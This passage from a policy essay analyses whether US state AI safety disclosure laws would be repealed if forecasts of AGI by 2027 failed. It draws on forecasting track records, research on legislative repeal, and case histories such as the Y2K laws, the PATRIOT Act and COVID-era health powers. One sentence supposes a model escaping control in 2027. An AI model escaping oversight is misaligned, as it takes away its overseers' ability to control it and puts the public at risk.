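All these calculations assume that people can tell whether AGI exists. Forethought's essay compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud from the valley, but as the mist thickens around them they can't tell exactly when they entered it. The essay cites a February 2026 Nature article arguing that the best current models should already count as AGI. The essay favors a higher bar but accepts that the question is debatable. Marcus, by contrast, expected no AGI before the end of the decade. The same dispute could easily continue into 2028.

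AI could also pass one threshold in 2027 and miss another. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people have read too much into METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic. That finding concerns the automation of AI research. AI that beat human AI researchers might still fall short of experts in other fields, for example because companies could not collect enough data from those fields. Kokotajlo would then have been right about AI research, but AGI as his group defines it would not exist.

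Secrecy could also delay a verdict. Redwood expects employees of AI companies to be able to judge fairly easily whether AI has automated their own research, but outsiders might have to wait if the companies did not release their most capable models.

### Have forecasters expected too much?

Most AI forecasters underestimated progress over the past 18 months, though opponents of regulation who cite a missed AGI date will probably add that forecasters always exaggerate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with results and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The table gives some of the largest misses.

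| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
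| AI solves an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

By October 2026 AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who had predicted this, and Marcus had called his prediction "pure fantasy". Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. It even underestimated the leading company's revenue, forecasting $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

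Todd chose which forecasts to score, and other forecasts had less dramatic results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%, though the median forecast for a hacking test was 20 percentage points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters rightly expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment so far. Rapid progress on tests and in sales does not show that AGI is close.

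The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, and they did so only slightly. Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. If the same ratio held for Anthropic's forecast, which looked about two years ahead, powerful AI would arrive between early 2027 and early 2031. The ratio may not hold over longer periods, but it suggests that Anthropic could miss its date by several years and still be closer than people who expected AGI in the second half of the century.

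### If AGI is late but AI is dangerous

AI could do great harm in 2027 without meeting anyone's definition of AGI. Anthropic had caught foreign adversaries trying to use its technology to build weapons, according to the R Street Institute column that mocks predictions of doom. Redwood gave powerful AI only a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, but thought it more likely than not within ten years and considered society badly unprepared. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about dates but agreed that even the lower probability was high enough to require a serious plan.

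A major cyberattack or an escaped model in 2027 would strengthen the case for SB 53 and similar laws, whether or not the forecasts came true. If AGI did not arrive and AI caused no serious harm, supporters would find those laws harder to defend because they would have no recent disaster to cite.

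## How often are laws repealed, and what keeps them in force?

Laws that have become hard to defend usually stay in force anyway. Research on American legislation suggests that legislatures often amend laws but rarely repeal them, and that a law's fate depends more on which party holds power than on whether the original argument for it is still sound. Most of this research concerns Congress, so it is only a rough guide to the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

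### How often laws end

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed federal programmes through later Congresses and found that Congress commonly restructured or ended them, contrary to the common belief that government programmes never die. According to the political scientist Eric Patashnik and the historian Julian Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Berry and colleagues put a spending programme's chance of being ended at 1% a year for its first ten years, slowly declining after that. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Patashnik gave the yearly chance of "mutating or dying" over the same period as 4–5%. On these figures, Congress is three or four times as likely to restructure a young programme as to end it.

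If a law's risk of repeal is *h* each year, its chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*, because it must survive every one of those years.

| Yearly risk | Where the rate comes from | Survival over 5 years | Survival over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Death of a young spending programme, from Berry and colleagues | 95% | 90% |
| 2% | Illustration only | 90% | 82% |
| 4% | Restructuring or death, low end of Patashnik's range | 82% | 66% |
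| 5% | Restructuring or death, high end of Patashnik's range | 77% | 60% |

These rates may not fit a disclosure law well. A spending programme depends on Congress for money, which gives its opponents regular chances to attack it, whereas a duty to publish a safety plan stays in force without any further vote.

Suppose an AI law has a 2% risk of repeal each year from 2027 to 2036, and a failed AGI forecast doubles that risk in 2028 and 2029 only. The law's chance of surviving all ten years falls from 82% to 78% (0.98⁸ × 0.96²). If the failure instead raised the risk to 10% in those two years, the chance would be 69%. If it doubled the risk from 2028 through 2036, the chance would be 68%. These rates are invented, but at similar rates a brief loss of support has to be severe to do as much harm as a moderate one that lasts.

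Some published estimates of repeal are much higher because they include partial repeals. The political scientist Jordan Ragusa tracked landmark federal laws passed from 1951 to 2006 and recorded any formal repeal of their provisions. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), Ragusa applied the results to the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. The estimated chance that at least part of the law would be repealed was 52% in the next Congress if Republicans won only the House in 2010, and 69% in the following Congress if they won full control of the government in 2012.

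The 52% is the chance that the act would lose at least one provision within two years, and Ragusa guessed that it had 1,300. If every provision ran the same independent risk, that risk would be about one in 1,800. A statute with 20 provisions would then have only a 1% chance of losing any over the same period. This calculation is cruder than Ragusa's model, but it shows why the 52% doesn't apply to a short AI law.

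Evidence on state policies covers a longer period. *How long do policy changes matter?* summarizes economist Zach Freitas-Groff's research on more than 800 state policies that went to referendums after 1900 and came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage. Policies that barely passed and policies that barely failed had almost equal support, so later differences between the two groups should mostly be due to passage itself. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. A constant repeal risk of about 0.2% a year would leave 80% of laws in place after a century. The AI laws were passed by legislatures, not referendums, but Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of ordinary legislation.

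Large public campaigns for repeal are rare and usually fail. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, used newspaper coverage and party platforms to identify the major campaigns to repeal domestic measures since 1900. They found three, against Prohibition, the Taft–Hartley labour law of 1947 and the Affordable Care Act, and only the first succeeded. Congress has repealed other important laws with less public conflict. The parties' platforms have also included several dozen other calls for repeal, most of them now forgotten. If politicians call for the repeal of an AI law in January 2028, that alone will be weak evidence that repeal is near.

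### What raises or lowers the risk

Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* reports an analysis of every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years, in which repeals were less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills. One reason is that a repeal leaves little to bargain over, since members must choose between the existing law and whatever came before it. An amendment gives them many more options. For example, a company that dislikes New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents could offer to accept the rest of the law in exchange for California's 15-day deadline.

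Legislatures can also amend laws very early. New York rewrote its RAISE Act before it took effect, and *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?* by Brenner and Fazekas describes frequent changes to new laws across Europe.

Party politics explains most of the timing of major repeals in Congress. Ragusa and Nate Birkhead studied major repeals from 1877 to 2012 and summarised their findings in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015). Repeals were most likely when the majority party was united and had just won power after a long time in the minority. Republicans met both conditions in 1995. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the party's unity would have roughly tripled the probability of repeal at that point. Over the next few years, Congress repealed the national speed limit, the main cash welfare programme and the Glass–Steagall banking law.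 Control of both Congress and the presidency was only a weak predictor of repeal.

Ragusa also found little evidence that Congress repeals laws to fix defective policy, and regards claims that it does as cover for partisan aims. If this is right, a failed AGI forecast would seldom cause a repeal by itself, but it could give a majority that already wanted to repeal an AI law a respectable reason to do so. Democrats controlled both legislative chambers in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their AI laws, so Republicans would have to win majorities there before this kind of partisan repeal could happen.

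War legislation is a partial exception, because Congress often repeals it soon after the war ends. A failed AGI forecast would also seem to remove the reason for a law, but less conclusively than the end of a war, which everyone can see. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, people will still disagree about whether it is coming in 2029 and whether existing AI is dangerous without it.

Political compromise may make laws more likely to be amended but less likely to be repealed. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that diverse coalitions produce less durable laws than strong, unified ones. In a later project report, they added that Congress amends laws sooner if they were passed under divided government (when different parties control different branches or chambers). Ragusa's study of landmark laws measured repeal instead, and found that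 divided government at passage made policies more durable, at least over a long period. A compromise could easily have both effects, because it leaves details that each side wants to change but gives both sides some reason to keep the law.

Divided government after a law passes protects it, because the party that passed it can often block its repeal. Ragusa estimated that divided control lowers the risk of repeal by 25%, and that the risk falls by 20% if the party that passed the law still holds at least one chamber. If the two effects multiply, the risk falls by 40% when both conditions hold.

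The size of the original majority matters too. Patashnik and Zelizer cite a finding by Maltzman and Shipan that the more members vote against a bill, the more likely a later Congress is to amend it. They suspect amendment is even more likely when the opposition party votes against the bill as a bloc. Illinois's SB 315 passed almost unanimously, which by this measure makes it less likely to be amended.

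The risk of repeal also changes with a law's age. In Ragusa's 2010 study, it rose for about ten years after passage and then fell. *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis's study of federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, puts the highest risk of termination earlier, at about five years. Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians end an agency only after they have had time to learn about it. The state AI laws date from 2025 and 2026, so their riskiest years would run from about 2030 to 2036. If a forecast failed at the end of 2027, the laws' risk of repeal would still be rising.

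### How a law creates supporters or enemies

Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the ways a law changes the politics around it. Social Security gave older Americans money to protect and made them more active in politics. The G.I. Bill, which paid for veterans' education, gave many of them a stronger sense of civic duty. Patashnik and Zelizer distinguish the resources a law hands out, its effect on how people see themselves and government, and the institutions that support it. A law with weak feedback has few defenders when its opponents return.

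In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik examines why some praised reforms last while later politicians erode others. According to Brown University's summary, lasting reforms replace the old arrangement of interests around a policy with a new one. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also arranged to abolish the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had shielded them from competition, so airlines that wanted the old protection back no longer had an agency to provide it. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many loopholes but didn't change Congress's procedures for writing tax laws, so lobbyists kept their access and the loopholes returned.

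Feedback can also weaken a law by giving people a reason to organise against it. In 1988 Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act by a large majority. The act gave older people prescription drug coverage and charged the better-off among them extra to help pay for it. The richest would have paid $800 more a year, which was less than the insurance was worth. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the full $800, and support collapsed even among poorer people who stood to gain the most. Congress repealed the act by large margins about a year after passing it.

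That case gives supporters of AI laws reason to worry. The act had broad support at passage and was still repealed, so Illinois's near-unanimous votes do not guarantee that its AI law will last. The repeal also followed a false account of what the act did. In 2028, opponents could likewise tell voters that the duties in the state AI laws depended on an AGI that never came. That would be false, but voters who had not read the statutes might believe it. However, a disclosure rule would probably anger fewer voters than an $800 charge did, so such a rapid repeal is less likely.

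Opponents can use a law's origins against it, even when they describe those origins accurately. Patashnik and Zelizer predicted that the Dodd–Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, would be easier to attack once the stock market was booming, because opponents could describe it as a response to a crash long past. A law passed during a period of alarm about AGI would have the same weakness.

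Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies create their own support over time or that people change their minds in response to them, which casts doubt on how much feedback matters. Attention to a policy peaks around the vote and then fades, and the policy stays in place because politicians are busy with other things. Policies that affected more people directly or had received more news coverage beforehand were somewhat less persistent.

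The two accounts imply different dangers for AI laws. If laws need active supporters, a disclosure law is at risk whenever its supporters lose interest. If laws last because nobody revisits them, the greater danger is renewed attention, which a widely reported failure of the AGI forecast might bring. Continued arguments about AI would also draw attention to these laws, even if the forecast came true, so inattention may protect AI laws less than it protected most of the policies Freitas-Groff studied.

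### Who would defend a disclosure law?

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 mainly benefit the public, by providing more information and perhaps lowering the risk of catastrophe. Each person's benefit is small and hard to notice, so few people will campaign to keep these laws. Patashnik and Zelizer observe that such laws can still gain organised defenders if they create paying work. The yearly audits under Illinois's SB 315 do this, but they start only in 2028, so an auditing industry that depends on the law may barely exist when people start arguing about the failed forecast.

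The staff of New York's new office will have a professional interest in keeping the law, and developers' contributions to the office's costs give it some protection when legislators look for spending cuts. California's incident reports go to an existing emergency agency, which has less reason to defend SB 53 because it would continue without the law.

Developers that have already paid to comply with a law have less to gain from its repeal. A company can't recover what it spent on writing a safety framework and training staff to report incidents. It may even want the law to stay so that its competitors bear the same costs. But repealing a yearly audit requirement would still save the company money every year.

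Expectations about the law also affect how much companies invest. Maltzman and Shipan argue in their project report that rational firms will not spend money complying with a law they expect legislators to rescind or revise. A developer that expected a backlash in 2028 might therefore put off hiring compliance staff, and would then have more to gain if the backlash came. In this way, predictions that AI laws will collapse could make their collapse slightly more likely.

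The natural opponents are the large developers, trade associations and free-market think tanks. A few rich companies can organise much more easily than millions of members of the public. Ragusa argues that welfare programmes last because their benefits go to a concentrated group while everyone shares the cost. Disclosure laws lack this protection because their costs fall on a few companies and their benefits are spread across the population.

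Concentrated benefits don't fully protect a law either. Ragusa thought the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy subsidies had a good chance of surviving the Congress elected in 2024, partly because 18 House Republicans had asked their leader not to repeal the tax credits prematurely. But Congress cut back many of those credits in July 2025.

Publishing a framework costs a large developer little compared with its revenue, and a public campaign to abolish safety rules could damage its reputation. The developer would have more reason to seek longer deadlines, cheaper audits, lighter penalties, or a single federal standard in place of several state ones than to seek repeal. In 2017, after failing to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Republicans kept its requirement to buy health insurance but cut the penalty for not complying to $0. New York's legislature could similarly keep every duty in the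 RAISE Act and reduce the fines to zero.

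## What became of laws passed for Y2K and for declared emergencies?

No law seems to have been weakened or repealed because the computer disaster forecast for 1 January 2000 did not happen, although many people decided afterwards that the warnings had been foolish. Congress had put time limits in both of the laws it passed to prepare for the date, so opponents had nothing to gain from attacking them. The fate of laws passed in response to terrorism, gun violence and COVID-19 varied more, and depended more on expiry dates, organised supporters, new attacks and the burden on ordinary people than on whether anyone's prediction had come true.

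### Two laws with time limits

The Y2K problem arose because many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year and might read 2000 as 1900. Forecasts ranged from payroll errors to the collapse of power, banking and air traffic control.

Companies that found Y2K faults in their products were reluctant to say so, because customers might use the admission in court. Congress responded with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998). Plaintiffs generally could not use a company's statement in court to prove that its contents were true if it was labelled as a Y2K readiness disclosure. Anyone who sued over a false statement had to show by clear and convincing evidence that it was material, and that the company had known it was false, meant to deceive or been reckless. The Act also let competitors share fixes without breaking antitrust law. In *Statement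 on Signing the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*, President Clinton (1998) spoke of "an urgent need", with little over a year left before 2000.

The U.S. Congress's *Y2K Act* (1999) limited Y2K lawsuits. In most non-contract cases, each defendant had to pay only for its own share of the fault. The Act also capped punitive damages against small businesses and people of modest means at $250,000 or three times the compensation, whichever was less. It did not cover claims for injury or death.

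Both laws contained several end dates.

| Provision | Law | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defence for brief, unavoidable breaches of federal monitoring and reporting rules | 1999 | Breaches up to 30 June 2000 |
| Special rules for federal working groups on Y2K | 1998 | 31 December 2000 |
| Protection for companies' statements, and the antitrust exemption | 1998 | 14 July 2001 |
| National Y2K website | 1998 | 14 July 2002 |
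| Limits on lawsuits | 1999 | Failures before 1 January 2003 |

*Distributing liability* (Mulvin, 2020) describes a campaign for the second law by the US Chamber of Commerce and about ninety industry representatives. The research firm Gartner had predicted that damages claims could reach $1 trillion, more than it expected the repairs to cost. Trial lawyers and consumer groups objected that even temporary limits on liability would set a precedent for permanent ones. Clinton had promised a veto but signed the bill in July 1999.

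Neither law closely resembles an AI safety law, because both protected companies, whereas California's SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois impose duties on them. The businesses that might have demanded repeal after a false alarm had themselves asked for the Y2K Act. Its opponents could simply wait, because it covered only failures before 2003. The 2021 edition of the US Code, which arranges the laws of Congress by subject, still includes the Act's rules. An obsolete law can stay in the code for decades because removing it would take effort and achieve nothing.

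### The cost, the failures and the jokes

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American Y2K spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. It also cites a journalist's estimate of $500 billion worldwide. Another estimate put the world total at $320 billion, and there was no agreed method for counting the cost.

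Some computers failed, but people fixed most of the faults quickly. The committee's examples include late Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies, trouble with emergency phone lines in several places and a spy satellite that worked less well than usual. The worst harm that Mulvin reports happened in Sheffield, England, where 154 pregnant women received incorrect prenatal test results because of a date error. At least two terminations resulted.

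Ridicule began quickly. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* asked whether the public had fallen for "the biggest global con of all time" and noted that Russia, China and small African nations had spent little and encountered few problems. According to Mulvin, people now widely remember Y2K as a "punchline".

The Y2K institutions closed mostly because they had finished their work. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, as its charter required. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* treated this as a pleasant surprise, since temporary government committees have a reputation for lasting for ever. However, the economist John Quiggin (2005) writes in *The Y2K scare* that officials wound up some government Y2K programmes within months, though they had planned to run them for years.

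### Was the alarm false?

Quiggin argues that most Y2K spending was wasted. If repairs had prevented a disaster, places that made few repairs should have suffered one. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw most embassy staff from some countries. Those countries had hardly any trouble, and neither did the many small businesses and schools in English-speaking countries that had done nothing to prepare.

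Quiggin adds that people could have predicted this. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would happen during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in the following year. That implies slightly less than twice as many in 2000. He says nobody reported a critical system failure in 1999, so the best forecast for 2000 was also none. He thinks most organisations should have repaired in advance only the systems that could not be allowed to stop, and fixed other faults as they appeared.

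The Senate committee judged that the spending had been necessary. It admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising" and offered several explanations:

- Countries that started late could use American software tools and experience, and did more work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised.
- Multinational companies repaired their foreign offices and pushed their host countries to prepare.
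- Many organisations turned their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem.
- Others switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty that night.

The committee also believed that governments had hidden failures. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the international Y2K centre, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them. A British business magazine made a similar case two months after the rollover. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) conceded that the Italian and Spanish governments had been less active in public, but said that their large companies had not ignored the problem.

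Quiggin answers some of these points. Advocates of mass repair had said that staff must check huge numbers of individual devices, which Italy could not have done by borrowing American software. If Italy had managed by copying others, Australia could have saved money by doing the same. Italy also had enough computers to be at risk, and on the usual account of the bug, countries with older machines should have fared worse.

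The two sides disagree less about critical systems than their conclusions suggest. Quiggin accepts that repairs prevented some problems. Even Italy repaired its critical systems, so the Italian case cannot show what would have happened if nobody had repaired a bank's or a power company's computers. It is strong evidence, though, against the claim that every office had to test every device. The committee's figures support Quiggin on this point. In early 1999 experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips (the small processors inside machines such as lifts) to fail, but by the last quarter tests suggested a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

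Both sides were also judging their own work. The committee had spent nearly two years urging people to prepare, and Quiggin had publicly predicted in 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble. No government seriously studied the costs and benefits, which could have settled the matter. Quiggin's *Y2K*, a post written 25 years after the event, concludes that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

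### Why successful prevention looks like a false alarm

A quiet day is what people would expect if the danger was never real, and also if it was real and the precautions worked. Suppose an engineer starts out thinking that the bug is as likely to be dangerous as harmless. If it is harmless, 1 January will certainly be quiet. If it is dangerous and the repairs have a 95% chance of working, the day will be quiet with probability 0.95. After a quiet day, the engineer's belief that the bug was dangerous should fall only from 50% to 49%, because

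0.95 / (0.95 + 1) ≈ 0.49

In a country that had repaired nothing, a dangerous bug might have had only a 20% chance of causing no trouble. A quiet day there should reduce the engineer's belief that the bug was dangerous to 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. This is why people arguing about Y2K keep returning to how much repair work Italy really did.

AI may have no good comparison case like Italy. A company usually sells the same model everywhere, so a precaution it takes because of California's law also protects people in states without such a law. Developers beyond the reach of these laws could provide a partial comparison, but their models differ in other ways too. If 2027 ends without AGI or a catastrophe, supporters could credit safety rules with helping to prevent a catastrophe, and opponents could say there had been nothing to prevent. Safety rules that only require companies to publish plans could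 not explain why AGI itself was late.

Supporters of AI laws may have evidence that the officials who worked on Y2K lacked. Companies had no incentive to report Y2K faults they had fixed, so much of the evidence disappeared. The state AI laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some that injure nobody. By early 2028, those reports could show that dangerous failures were happening and how developers had stopped them, but they could equally show that there had been almost none.

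Quiggin's explanation for the overspending also suggests why a false alarm might not lead to repeal. A manager who argued against Y2K repairs would save the company some money if right, but would be blamed for any failure. A manager who ordered every repair risked little, because if nothing went wrong, the manager could credit the repairs. A legislator deciding whether to repeal an AI law in 2028 would face a similar choice. Keeping the law means that a few companies go on paying for compliance, but voters will blame a legislator who votes for repeal if an AI system then helps someone kill a hundred people.

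### Emergency laws that ended and emergency laws that stayed

Britain's temporary terrorism law lasted more than 25 years. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974, which killed 21 people. The Act let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers ban people from Great Britain. These powers would lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed them. Parliament kept doing so, and passed new versions of the Act in 1976, 1984 and 1989, as the Irish Republican Army and other groups continued their attacks.

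The Labour Party voted against renewal for years while in opposition, but in government it replaced the Act with a permanent one, the Terrorism Act 2000. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 had by then ended most of the violence in Northern Ireland. The law outlived the emergency that had produced it because ministers had a broader justification that included international terrorism.

The USA PATRIOT Act, passed in October 2001 after the September 11 attacks, had a more mixed history. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It repeatedly renewed the other two, along with a related power from a 2004 law. All three lapsed briefly in June 2015 while Congress argued over the mass collection of phone records that Edward Snowden had revealed. Congress then restored them with tighter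 rules. They lapsed again in March 2020. The House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal, and President Trump threatened a veto.

Congress let the 1994 ban on assault weapons expire at the end of its ten-year term in September 2004. The ban covered the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic guns and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend it. But the extension was an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, and the Senate then rejected the whole bill. House leaders never held a vote on renewal. If the law had been permanent, its opponents would have needed to pass a repeal bill through a Senate in which 52 members had just voted to keep the ban.

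#### Two laws that lapsed through inaction

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a federal security programme for chemical plants, ended even though almost nobody in the House wanted it to. It required plants to report any dangerous chemicals they held and, if the risk was high, to carry out an approved security plan. Congress had extended the programme four times, and the chemical distributors' trade association wanted another extension, according to *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*, an article carried by both HSToday and MCAC (2023), a security centre in Maryland.

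In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two more years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), a motion to consider the bill was blocked in the Senate, senators left for their summer break, and the programme expired on 28 July. In a speech two days earlier, Senator Rand Paul had complained that the rules burdened businesses and duplicated those of other agencies. In the quoted passages, he does not argue that the feared terrorist attack had failed to come.

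Once the law lapsed, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, announced in *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* that it could no longer inspect plants or require them to follow their security plans. Plants could keep their fences and cameras, but they could no longer check staff against the government's terrorist watch list, because they needed the agency to do it. If an AI disclosure law lapsed, companies could likewise go on publishing safety plans, but the state would lose its right to incident reports.

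The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 resembles the first Y2K law because it protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats. Its ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress has not renewed it for another long term, which Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible. Paul wants Congress to add a ban on government pressure over social media posts, a subject the law does not cover.

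Congress has since revived the law through stopgap spending bills, with gaps between them. The latest extended it to 11 December 2026, five days from now (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In November, 35 business groups asked for ten more years. The House had put such an extension in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate had not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Paul's position will soon weaken, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, from the law firm WilmerHale, November 2026).

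Companies have kept sharing information in the meantime. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought uncertainty might have discouraged other organisations from starting. Short renewals can evidently preserve most of a law's effect for organisations already using it, while giving newcomers little reason to invest.

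### The backlash after COVID-19

Governments' response to COVID-19 provoked a much larger reaction than Y2K, although the disease killed more than a million Americans. The Kaiser Health News article *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic* (Weber and Barry-Jester, 2021) reported that legislators in all 50 states had proposed bills to limit public health powers, and that at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently weakened them. In at least 16 states, the new laws restricted health officials' power to order masks, quarantine or isolation. By March 2023, the Washington Post had counted at least 30 states with laws limiting public health authority, nearly all with Republican legislatures.

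More than half the states weakened their health laws within about 18 months of the first lockdowns. This was much faster than Berry and colleagues' 1% yearly death rate for young federal programmes would suggest, although most of these states amended their health laws rather than abolished them. In Idaho, for example, county commissioners gained the power to veto countywide health orders. Many of the powers were much older than COVID-19, and officials had used them against diseases such as tuberculosis. Legislators who were angry about COVID-19 also changed the rules for all later emergencies.

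A correct warning therefore doesn't protect a law if people resent what the government does under it. Governors and health officials had closed schools, churches and businesses, and everyone knew who had given the orders. People also disagreed about whether each measure had worked, and those disputes were hard to settle because prevention is hard to prove. A ban on advanced AI could provoke similar anger if it took away products that people used every day, but few people would notice a law requiring a company to publish a safety plan.

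### What separated the outcomes

The table sets out the features that might explain these different fates.

| Law | Time limit | Organised support | New shock | Cost to ordinary people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K laws | Matched to the problem | Business groups | None | Weaker rights to sue | Ended as planned |
| British terrorism powers, 1974 | Six months at first | Police and ministers | Repeated bombings | Detention, mainly of Irish people | Permanent from 2000 |
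| PATRIOT Act surveillance provisions | Four years | Security agencies | Later attacks, then the Snowden leaks | Loss of privacy, mostly unseen | 14 of 16 permanent; the rest lapsed |
| Assault weapons ban | Ten years | Gun-control groups, against a strong gun lobby | Columbine school shooting, 1999 | Some guns and magazines off the market | Expired in 2004 |
| Chemical plant security | Repeated extensions | The regulated industry | Fertiliser plant explosion in West, Texas, 2013 | Very little | Lapsed in 2023 |
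| 2015 cyber law | Ten years | Business groups and federal officials | A rise in AI-assisted hacking | Very little | Lapsed in 2025; revived for short periods |
| State public health powers | Often none | Health officials | The pandemic itself | Closures, masks and quarantine | Cut in at least 30 states |

Expiry dates made the most obvious difference to whether laws lasted. The chemical programme and the cyber law both had broad support and would probably still be in force if Congress had made them permanent, but opponents needed only to block a vote on renewal. Yet a law with an expiry date can last, as the British powers did, and lacking one did not protect the health powers. California's, New York's and Illinois's AI laws have no general expiry date.

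Organised support helped to keep laws in force, but not reliably. Business groups have probably helped to bring the cyber law back after each lapse, but the chemical distributors could not save their programme. Security agencies had an advantage over both groups because they could warn legislators that the public would demand an explanation if Congress removed a power and an attack followed, and few politicians want to take that risk soon after a bombing.

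New shocks gave supporters more reasons to renew laws. The 35 business groups in Starks's report argued that AI systems can now exploit software flaws "at machine speed", a danger that few in Congress had in mind in 2015. Likewise, a serious AI incident in 2027 could give legislators a reason unrelated to AGI to keep SB 53. But the assault weapons ban still expired five years after the Columbine shooting. Shocks seem to help renewal most when they are recent and opposition is weak.

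These cases are too few and too different for anyone to measure each feature's effect, and none is a law that imposed costly duties on companies because of a dated forecast that then failed. Still, the assault weapons ban, the chemical programme and the cyber law ended because members of Congress disagreed about guns, the burden on business and free speech, and used the expiry dates as an opportunity to act on those disagreements. Congress did not end them because a predicted danger had failed to appear by a given day.

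### AGI has no certain date

Mulvin writes that Y2K combined "a definite date with indefinite dangers". Because the date was known, Congress could choose time limits that left a few months or years for late faults. Nobody can do that for AGI, whose date is as uncertain as its dangers. The Pentagon's AGI committee is due to close at the end of 2027, which may be before AGI arrives, after it arrives, or while people are still arguing about whether it has.

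Y2K also had a definite end, because within months it was clear that society had survived and the date could not recur. If AGI has not arrived by January 2028, it could still arrive later that year or in 2035. Safety campaigners will therefore be able to argue that the danger is only delayed, which Y2K officials could not argue for long. That gives legislators a reason to keep a law in force after a forecast date passes without AGI, though the reason would weaken if this kept happening.

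A fixed expiry date suited the Y2K laws because the problem would end at about the same time. In an AI law, it would only set the date of the next political fight over the law. If the law expired at the end of 2027, supporters would need a majority to renew it just as newspapers were reporting that the AGI forecast had failed. If it expired in 2032, they would still need a majority, but they would have several more years of incident reports to support their case.

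## What became of population policy after the predicted famines did not come?

Predictions of AGI by 2027 are more like the famine predictions American writers made in the 1960s than like the Y2K warnings, because the famine forecasters named a rough period rather than a specific day and could move it once it had passed. The famines never came on anything like the predicted scale, but the failure of the forecasts did not by itself end any of the four large population policies that drew on the same alarm. India's sterilisation campaign ended when the government that ran it was voted out. Abortion politics did the most to change American population policy, both at home and abroad. China kept its one-child limit until 2016, by which time its leaders had begun to worry about too few births.

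### What the forecasters said

In *The Population Bomb*, the Stanford biologist Ehrlich (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. Later in the book he was less exact, writing that if the pessimists were right, massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's". He advised readers to plan on the assumption that the pessimists were right. According to The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, the book sold more than 2 million copies and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times.

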